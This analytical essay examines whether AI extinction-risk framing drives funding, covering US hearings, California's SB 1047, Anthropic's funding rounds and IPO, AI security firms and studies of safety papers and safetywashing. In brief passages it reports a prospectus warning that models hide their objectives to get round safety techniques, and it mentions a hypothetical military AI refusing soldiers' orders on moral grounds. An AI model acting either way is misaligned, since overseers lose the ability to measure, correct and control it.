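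In 2026, lawmakers discussed both AI's economic benefits and its dangers. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* describes a hearing at which a Siemens executive said that industrial AI had halved machine downtime. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution told senators that the country had missed its 2019 goal of doubling AI research funding. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Min's office, reports that an April roundtable held by members of a House subcommittee turned to fears of destruction. Their worries included civil servants putting sensitive data into chatbots, fake pornography, and a military AI that might refuse, on moral grounds, to let soldiers use lethal force. Funding research on all three would require three different programmes.

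### California's SB 1047

The most heated American argument over a safety bill was about California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

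Some opponents said the bill was by and for doomers. Yann LeCun said it rested on an illusion of existential risk promoted by a few think tanks, referring partly to the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, complained that it concentrated on hypothetical extreme risks and largely ignored proven ones such as misinformation and discrimination. Critics of the AI companies had developed this distraction argument, which was now helping the companies oppose the bill.

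The opponents also raised practical objections that would hold even if extinction were a real danger. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that companies would stop releasing models for others to modify if they might be liable for the results, and that university researchers depend on such models. Supporters, including Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, replied that the bill exempted small developers and mostly required companies to do what they had already promised. Anthropic judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

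The bill would have affected research funding only indirectly. It would have created a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, but made it dependent on a later appropriation and named no sum. The argument over liability helped defeat a plan that Li, who had long campaigned for public computing of this kind, might otherwise have supported.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was making critical decisions. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law also revived the plan for CalCompute, again subject to a later appropriation.

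New York created a similar cluster without a fight over safety. In 2024 the state committed more than $250 million to Empire AI, a computing centre for its universities, which Governor Kathy Hochul promoted as a source of jobs and research for the public good. The economic framing may have helped. But California also had a budget deficit of tens of billions of dollars that year, which would have made any new cluster hard to fund.

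### Research budgets or rules for companies

| Request | Outcome by mid-2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Funding for AI safety research (Marcus, May 2023) | Up to $10 million appropriated for the safety institute | 10 months |
| Money for NIST to improve testing (Amodei, July 2023) | The same $10 million, then at least $55 million for NIST's AI work | 7½ months, then 2½ years |
| National AI Research Resource (Amodei, July 2023) | Pilot launched, then $30 million appropriated for it | 6 months, then 2½ years |
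| Safety spending equal to capability spending (Bengio, July 2023) | Nothing comparable | – |
| Federal licensing agency (Altman, May 2023) | No law | – |
| CalCompute (SB 1047, 2024) | Vetoed, then revived in SB 53 without money | – |

Most witnesses asked mainly for rules, and Congress did not pass the ones they wanted. Its most notable AI rule in these years was the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes platforms remove sexual images posted without consent, including AI-made ones. The act addresses a present harm, which counts against the idea that talk of extinction had taken over federal lawmaking. States passed the broader rules on leading developers.

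Testimony may have helped to secure the 2024 funding of $10 million, but it does not explain the larger 2026 sums well. Those came long after the witnesses spoke, in the first full budget after a stopgap year, when the chairs of both appropriations committees were stressing competitiveness. The budget calendar and competition with China seem to have mattered more than fear of catastrophe.

Rules could still have a larger effect on research than appropriations do, if Russell is right that a company facing a recall will spend its own money on safety. No federal law has tested his proposal, and the companies don't publish their safety budgets in enough detail to show how state laws have affected them.

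The 2027 budget is a better test than earlier ones of whether public alarm affects funding, because part of it predates the surge in alarm that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. The House committee's report encourages the National Science Foundation to support research on AI's implications for society, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), though this wording does not provide any money. In *FY27 Appropriations*, Federal Budget IQ expected another stopgap until at least early December. If the final law gives the testing centre far more than $10 million, and the House bill did not, the alarm will be a plausible cause.

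## What venture investment records show

In May 2026, private investors put $65 billion into Anthropic, which had introduced itself five years earlier as "an AI safety and research company". By comparison, Congress allowed the government's AI testing centre up to $10 million for that year. If 1% of the Anthropic investment went to safety research, the $650 million would exceed all of Coefficient Giving's public AI and catastrophic-risk grants in 2025. But investors leave spending decisions to the company's managers, and AI companies publish little about how much they spend on safety.

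Investment records show who paid, when, and how the company described itself at the time, so they can help test the popular claim that AI companies warn of doom because the warnings bring in money.

### The claim that doom sells

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype". Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) quotes him defining it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He was writing in 2021 about academics and journalists who believed companies' boasts that their software could control people's behaviour. By warning about the software, they made it sound more powerful than it was. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises his 2024 complaint that such researchers prefer to study fashionable technology that few people use yet, and neglect what is hurting people now.

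In a podcast with Vinsel, Vice later applied the term "criti-hype" to talk of extinction, and in 2026 several writers accused AI companies of it or something close to it. ScheerPost (2026) argued in May that investors might think Anthropic worth $1 trillion if its newest model could destroy the internet. It mistook the valuation Anthropic hoped to reach for the sum it hoped to raise. In September, Tenbarge (2026) called apocalyptic warnings "a tried-and-true way to build market hype" in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*.

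Richard Seymour, who wrote the Jacobin essay, does not think Jacob Coxon or Evan Hubinger was lying about the risk of extinction. He thinks the belief itself is good for business, because people who hold it can say they must build the technology before someone worse does. His argument is therefore hard to answer with evidence of sincerity, which defenders of the companies usually offer.

Newport argues in *Dear AI Companies* that the companies either believe their warnings and should stop work at once, or don't believe them and are frightening millions of people for money. He calls the practice "doom trolling". Anthropic's defence is that less cautious rivals would go on building without it. Newport mocks this by imagining Ford making the same excuse for trucks that burst into flames. But a person could honestly believe Anthropic's defence, even if it is a bad excuse.

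The critics also disagree about who the warnings are meant to influence. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* says they are meant to convince investors that the technology is hugely important and that Anthropic is the responsible company to back. Gary Marcus thinks the companies' talk of slowing down is "pre-IPO marketing" meant to calm the public, while David Sacks thinks Anthropic wants regulation that would sideline its competitors. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), an AFP story, reports both views. Funding records can't be used to test claims about the public or regulators, but if the warnings impress investors, investment should follow.

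### Anthropic's funding rounds

Anthropic is the obvious company to check, since it warns more often than most and has announced its funding rounds since 2021.

| Announced | Raised | Led by | How Anthropic described the purpose or the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn | Research towards "steerable, interpretable, and robust" AI |
| 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried | Exploring the safety properties of large models |
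| May 2023 | $450 million | Spark Capital | "AI research and products that put safety at the frontier" |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | ICONIQ | An "intelligence platform" for businesses and developers |

Anthropic's first two funding rounds raised $704 million before ChatGPT was released, and people with ties to effective altruism led both. Anthropic (2021) also listed as first-round investors Dustin Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which later became Polaris Ventures, according to the EA Forum. The money was for research that a grantmaker would recognise as work on catastrophic risk. When it announced the second round, Anthropic had about 40 staff and planned to study its models' internal workings further to check that the safeguards worked.

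Anthropic's concern with safety was probably a large part of its appeal to these investors. But Tallinn did not need Anthropic to alarm him about AI. He had been an early investor in DeepMind, which was founded in 2010 with the aim of building human-level AI (Salon, 2024). The investors' earlier beliefs explain their investment better than any publicity does.

Commercial investors became the main backers in 2023, when Anthropic listed Google, Salesforce and Zoom's venture arm among its investors and added products to its pitch. By 2025 the lead investors included Fidelity, and Anthropic (2025) attributed the investment to its "continued momentum" with customers.

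The price of Anthropic's next funding round seems to have been settled before Dario Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", a January 2026 essay on dangers such as rogue AI and weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion seventeen days after the essay appeared, and the New Republic finds the timing suspicious. But the Wall Street Journal had reported in early January, before the essay, that Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of $350 billion, and adding the $30 billion gives $380 billion. The essay could have contributed to the round's growth from a reported $10 billion.

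The 17-day gap also means little because the company issues warnings every few weeks and raised money three times in 2026, so almost any round would closely follow a warning. A better test is whether money came faster or at a higher price after unusually prominent warnings, and in 2023 it didn't. Anthropic's May round came two months after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, when extinction was constantly in the news, and raised $130 million less than the company's round before ChatGPT's release. Much larger investments from Amazon and Google followed later that year.

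ChatGPT's success fits the record better, at least for OpenAI. Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in January 2023, two months after the chatbot's release and two months before the pause letter. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI showing up. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead over OpenAI largely to its early focus on business customers.

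Safe Superintelligence and AMI Labs are useful to compare because neither had a product when it raised its first large sum. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and had raised $1 billion by September, at a reported value of $5 billion. Yann LeCun, who has mocked extinction warnings for years, raised about $1 billion for AMI Labs in March 2026, at a reported value of $3.5 billion before the new investment. His backers included Jeff Bezos, who has called the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped". Investors seem to have been paying for a famous scientist in both cases, whatever the scientist's view of AI risk. But the deals were 18 months apart and prices for AI companies rose in between, so investors may still have paid a modest premium for the "safe" label.

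### Who has stopped talking about extinction

The journalist Garrison Lovely made a related argument in The Obsolete Newsletter two years after ChatGPT's release. He reasoned that if talk of extinction raised share prices, the heads of the biggest technology companies would be spreading it, but he found that only Elon Musk had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven while his company's value grew about eightfold.

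Nvidia sells chips to everyone in the industry, so it had no need to persuade investors that AI mattered, but a small laboratory with no revenue does. One reader replied to Lovely that Sam Altman appeared to have used extinction risk to win support for OpenAI and dropped the subject when it stopped being useful. In 2015 Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and by November 2023 he didn't think people would go extinct. Lovely largely accepted that the reader could be right and thought OpenAI had gained most from talk of extinction, though he guessed that Altman had believed in the risk in 2015.

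In June 2026, as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares, their leaders softened their warnings about job losses, while both companies gave more prominence to warnings about AI that designs its own successors. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) reports that Amodei, who had predicted a white-collar bloodbath, now talked of new demand for workers, and that Altman said he had been "pretty wrong" about office jobs. A critic can explain both changes by saying that job losses alienate customers while self-improving AI excites investors. But unless critics say in advance which warnings sell, the same kind of explanation would fit the opposite changes too.

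### What investors and the prospectus said

Two days after Coxon's resignation in September 2026, Axios asked analysts about investors' concerns for *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026). Naveen Sarma of S&P said that the end of civilisation does not generally come up in meetings with investors. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said investors were looking at revenue, but that the publicity was "what you want" before a share sale. Axios added that danger might be profitable because, if AI is a threat, companies and governments have to buy AI to defend themselves.

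But some investors feared that the talk would lead the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute their own, according to Paul Kedrosky, himself an investor. The government had already ordered Anthropic in June to suspend access to two of its models. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) treats that order as a threat to the share sale. Such an order is easier to justify when a company keeps describing its products as dangerous.

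When Anthropic published its prospectus in October, newspapers emphasized its warning that AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in the filing for Meta's listing. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, suggested that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways the company's "main selling point".

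The law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, and thorough disclosure protects them if investors sue later, so a prospectus is poor evidence of a sales technique. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company with no doomsday story, used 50,400 words to disclose its risks. Some of Anthropic's warnings are also bad advertising. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning that the company's models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline".

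The sale closed on 20 November. Anthropic and a few existing shareholders sold $93.5 billion of shares to the public, and seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion privately (Anthropic, 2026). All seven make chips or sell computing, so they had reasons to invest regardless of their views on extinction risk. The listing valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, one and a half times its May valuation. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* (2026) had mentioned reports of a $2 trillion target, so if the September alarm raised the price, it didn't raise it to that level.

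### Safety, security and fairness as businesses

Most companies that sell protection against AI's harms are far smaller than Anthropic, and they use several different labels. These sums come from company announcements and press reports:

| Label | Company | Investment or sale | What the money pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safe Superintelligence | $1 billion (2024), $2 billion (2025) | Research towards "safe superintelligence" |
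| Interpretability | Goodfire | $50 million (2025), $150 million (2026) | Ways to read and change what happens inside a model |
| Security | Irregular | $80 million (2025) | Tests of how well models can hack, and defences against them |
| Security | Protect AI | Sold to Palo Alto Networks in 2025, reportedly for over $500 million | Finding tampered models and other weak points |
| Security | CalypsoAI | Sold to F5 in 2025 for $180 million | Simulated attacks on AI systems, and filters to stop real ones |
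| Monitoring | Arthur | $42 million (2022) | Checking models in use for errors and bias |
| Responsible AI | Credo AI | $41 million in total by mid-2024 | Software for checking AI systems against rules, including on bias |

The table is only a selection, and purchase prices are not comparable with investments because a buyer pays for the whole company. Still, the most prominent firms dealing with bias raised tens of millions of dollars, while established security companies paid hundreds of millions for young AI security firms. Some bias auditors have no venture capital. One is ORCAA, a consultancy funded by its fees, whose founder, Cathy O'Neil, wrote a well-known book on harmful algorithms.

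AI security has a ready market because large companies already employ a head of information security, who has a budget and a list of suppliers. If a chatbot is tricked into revealing customer records, the company that runs it pays for the investigation, the lawyers and the lost business. F5 and Palo Alto Networks could also sell what they had bought to thousands of existing customers. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, told Axios that he worried much more about such failures than about the end of humanity, and cited a faulty update that cost the security company CrowdStrike a good part of its market value.

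A biased hiring program harms the applicants it rejects, who usually never find out. The employer pays only if somebody sues or a regulator acts. New York City tried to create a market for bias audits by requiring one every year for automated hiring tools, and began enforcing the rule in July 2023. Researchers then checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published an audit. Employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered their software, and the fine for a first violation was at most $500.

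Research on loss of control is hard to sell because the possible harm is too large for any customer to pay for. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer could cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to either. A customer might pay to protect its own data but would gain little by paying to prevent harm to everyone else. The likely buyers of this research are governments and AI companies.

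### How much the word matters

The product explains most of the investment gap between fairness and security. If Credo AI had called its bias checks "security", the head of information security would still have had no reason to buy them, since the personnel and legal departments handle hiring discrimination. The tests can be quite similar, since in both cases an engineer sends a model thousands of inputs and looks for answers it should not give, but different parties lose money when the model gives those answers.

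The label has more effect where the same work could go by either name. The company Irregular tests whether new models can break into computer networks. AI safety researchers call this a dangerous-capability evaluation and regard it as work on catastrophic risk. The venture firm Sequoia helped lead Irregular's $80 million funding round. METR, a nonprofit that runs related tests, depends on donations. But METR also declines payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so the two organizations differ in business model as well as label.

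Arthur is a partial example of relabelling. The company began by monitoring models for errors and bias. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, it launched a "firewall" for language models, borrowing the term from network security. The firewall was a new product, meant to block leaks of private data and harmful answers, so its launch does not show how much the name alone affected sales. To measure that, a company would have to sell the same tests to similar customers under two names and compare the orders.

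Security budgets also influence which research gets done. Customers want to stop outsiders from attacking the chatbots they use today, so the firms study those attacks. Most customers worry less about a model pursuing its own goals, although the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gave AI companies a reason to pay for secure test environments. Investors sometimes fund more basic research, as they did at Goodfire. Menlo Ventures, which runs a $100 million start-up fund with Anthropic, led Goodfire's 2025 round, and Anthropic also invested. Understanding how a model works can help its maker improve the product as well as make it safer, so investors may fund this research even if they don't care about catastrophe.

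### Investors on both sides of the argument

A few investors choose companies because they worry about AI. The most important, Jaan Tallinn, has had doubts about the results. In 2023 he told Semafor that having a safety-focused company such as Anthropic was great, but that founding another laboratory was also proliferation. It is hard to say whether his Anthropic investment counts as safety funding, because it paid for safety research and also for a new competitor in the race he wants to slow down.

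Smaller funds avoid the problem by backing firms that do not train leading models. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, launched the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund in 2025 to invest $100,000 in each young company it chose. In 2024 Entrepreneur First, a London firm that helps people start companies, ran a programme called "def/acc" for technologies that defend against threats such as pandemics and cyberattacks. Its name and purpose follow Vitalik Buterin's November 2023 essay on d/acc. This is one of the clearer cases in which funding followed a new frame and used its name, though the sums were small.

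Some investors who call for faster AI development have also funded safety work, or work described as safety. Eleven months after Andreessen attacked "existential risk" and "trust and safety" in his manifesto, his firm was among the investors in Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, had made that easier by telling Bloomberg that he meant "safe" as in nuclear safety, not as in "trust and safety", the usual name for departments that moderate content. Andreessen's firm also led the first investment in Promptfoo, whose software attacks a customer's AI system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo in March 2026.

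Peter Thiel, who has long complained that technology moves too slowly, was an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute. The LPE Project calls his support a "seminal event" in the growth of the tech industry's obsession with AI. In February 2026, Founders Fund, the venture firm he co-founded, helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion funding round.

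## What publication records show about the research itself

Funding for safety research matters only if it changes the research, and most academic research ends up in published papers. Each paper has a date, authors and a summary, so anyone can count papers by topic and year. Papers lag behind grants because a project can take a year or more to reach a conference.

*Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers from their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% of all papers to 6.4%. Ethics papers also rose, from 318 to 1,213, and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, although their share fell to 4.2% at the seven general conferences on machine learning and language processing.

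The number of safety papers at conferences rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, soon after both the extinction statement and the release of ChatGPT. The papers' subjects fit a response to ChatGPT better, since almost three-quarters were about interpretability, training models to follow people's preferences, or red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Fourteen were about scheming and deception, 11 about dangerous capabilities, two about controlling untrustworthy AI and one about biological risk, fewer than would be expected if talk of extinction had directed the work. These counts miss company reports and online preprints, where some work on those subjects appears.

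The topics of published papers also don't closely match those of the grants. By autumn 2024, evaluations and benchmarks had received about 68% of Open Philanthropy's technical safety money for that year. In Silva and Oduro's count, evaluations of harm or dangerous capabilities make up only 102 of 2,182 safety papers, or 5%. Much of the funded work may have come out later or outside the papers they counted.

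### Who writes with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller used co-authorship to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics research. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, dated 2020 to 2025, and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. A language model then discarded papers whose main topic was neither, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

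Roytburg and Miller then labelled each paper by keyword. They classed the 2,874 papers that matched only safety terms as safety papers, the 2,959 that matched only ethics terms as ethics papers, and the other 609 as mixed. They labelled authors according to their papers, and studied links among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

Of the co-author links, 83.1% joined two people from the same camp. This share is a measure of homophily, people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. To find out what chance would produce, Roytburg and Miller randomly reassigned the camp labels 1,000 times, keeping the co-author links fixed, and recalculated the share each time. With two camps of similar size, random labels put about half of the links within a camp, so 83.1% is far above chance.

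But the method produces some of that gap. Two people are linked if they wrote a paper together, and that paper also counts towards both of their labels, so a joint safety paper moves both of them towards the safety camp. An author with only safety papers could never be linked to an author with only ethics papers, because their joint paper would have to be both. The published percentages are consistent with each other if Roytburg and Miller put each mixed author, 51% of the network, into one camp. Shuffling the authors' labels removes the built-in connection between links and labels, which makes the real network look more divided by comparison. It would be fairer to shuffle the papers' labels and then work out each author's label again.

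The counts also depend on how the keyword lists divide the two fields. "Explainability" is a safety term and "transparency" an ethics term, so a study of how to tell people why software refused them a loan could be counted as either. Silva and Oduro, who used a narrower definition of safety, found almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers at many of the same conferences where Roytburg and Miller found about equal numbers.

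Roytburg and Miller also argue that the camps depend on a few people to connect them. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85% of the connections to 5% of papers, but in their results this figure is for authors. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and the best-connected 5% of authors appeared on 88.1% of these chains. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was 86.4%. Almost any co-author network depends on a few prolific people for its connections, so this result is little evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

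Their evidence on distance is somewhat better. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when labels were assigned at random. But such chains connected only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers are no closer to one another than to safety researchers.

The two fields are probably somewhat divided, but funding may not have caused the division. Safety researchers mostly train in computer science, while ethics also draws on law and the social sciences. The two fields also publish in different places. In Silva and Oduro's count, 97% of safety papers appeared at general conferences, while a third of ethics papers appeared at three specialist ones. Roytburg and Miller did not record who funded each paper. Adding the funders named in the acknowledgements to their data would show whether researchers change co-authors after a new grant.

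### Rewording for funders

Counts like these depend on the words in titles and abstracts, which researchers change when funding is at stake. The best evidence of this comes from fields outside AI.

In 2003 Republican members of Congress questioned several NIH grants, mostly for research on sexual behaviour. A congressional aide then sent the agency a list of more than 250 grants. The NIH reviewed them all and cancelled none. For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), Kempner interviewed 30 of the 162 researchers involved and surveyed 82. Of those surveyed, 51% said they now removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from titles and abstracts, often on the advice of NIH staff. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'," one researcher said. The changes went beyond wording for 24% of respondents, including 17% who had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them.

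Relabelling can therefore make framing look more powerful than it is. Anyone who searched these researchers' later proposals for the old words might have concluded that half of them had left the subject, three times the share who had dropped a study. Some effects can also go unrecorded. A count of cancelled grants would have found none, and no database would list the studies that researchers never proposed. Kempner learned of them only by asking researchers, and her figures may be too high, because people upset by the episode were perhaps more likely to answer.

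The NIH summaries that lost flagged words in 2025 can be compared with their earlier versions, which avoids relying on memory. Xie and colleagues gave reviewers 150 pairs of old and new summaries from projects that had lost every flagged term. In 46.7% of the pairs, both reviewers found that the new version had dropped or redefined some of the research. Among clinical trials linked to the grants, 4.5% had stopped by September 2026 where the summary no longer named the group being studied, compared with 2.5% where the summary was unchanged, a difference that could be chance. Eligibility rules changed more often, with seven of 45 trials no longer naming the group, compared with five of 105 where the summary was unchanged. The descriptions changed more than the trials did, at least in the first 18 months.

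AI projects have no trial registry, but many publish code and test data, which would show whether a renamed fairness project still compares error rates by race.

Economists seem to have changed both their wording and their subjects. Rohner and colleagues studied 28,081 economics working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. After lists of flagged words became public in early 2025, the share of papers that used such words about gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points at universities that rely heavily on federal money, relative to other American universities. The estimate is borderline statistically significant. About half of the fall came from papers whose main question concerned one of those subjects. Economists seem to have written about the environment as often as before, but with fewer of the listed words.

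The fall also appeared in papers that acknowledged no federal grant. If fear of losing money caused it, that fear affected work the government wasn't paying for. A count limited to federal grants would miss this effect of framing.

Rewording grant proposals has become common enough for people to automate it. *GrantCheck* describes an AI tool that helps research institutions adapt the language of their proposals to new policies. If many institutions use such tools, keyword counts of grants will become less reliable each year.

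Relabelling can also make a field that is in favour look larger than it is. Some of the 38-fold growth in safety papers may come from researchers continuing earlier work on making models reliable under a more fashionable name. Comparing the methods in 2025 safety papers with those in the same researchers' earlier papers would show how much.

### Safetywashing

"Safetywashing" means presenting work that mainly makes AI more capable as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for it. The researchers combined the scores of 26 chatbots on standard benchmarks of ability, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score for each model. Then they ranked the models on safety benchmarks and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means that the more capable model always scores as safer, and −100% means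 that it always scores as less safe.

| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answering expert questions, used to study how people can supervise AI | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Even treatment by age, sex and race | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
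| Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. A company could raise its score on these by training a larger model, which it would probably have done anyway.

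A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better in that respect, whatever the reason. Researchers can also compare two training methods on the same model, which holds most of its ability constant. Ren and colleagues accept this but found that people ignore such rules once a benchmark becomes popular. For example, Google DeepMind has reported a version of a bias test as a safety measure, although that version correlated 76.8% with capability and its designers meant it only as a comparison.

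Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, so the charge came from inside the field. They suggest three causes: work by well-known safety researchers counts as safety by default, companies want good publicity, and applicants want to appeal to grantmakers. They give no figures on grants, so the correlations show that safetywashing would be easy but don't show how often anyone does it for money. Changes in a company's vocabulary are similarly weak evidence. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's use of the word "safety" rose fivefold in 2023–2024, and that the word came to cover related concerns on its website. But a company with more products and regulators would probably have talked more about safety anyway.

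Silva and Oduro's count of 2,182 safety papers gives a rough idea of how much research could be affected. Of these, 511 (23%) are about training models to follow preferences or supervising very capable AI, two areas where the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues tested mostly measured capability. Many of the 511 may still be good safety research that used a poor measure. Another 19% are about red-teaming, where the newer benchmarks were largely separate from capability. Interpretability, the largest area at 35%, had no standard benchmark to test.

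The three main bias benchmarks that Ren and colleagues tested all had low correlations with capability. A donor who funds "safety" and leaves "ethics" to others could therefore pay for improvements that bigger models would have brought anyway and turn down work on problems that would remain.
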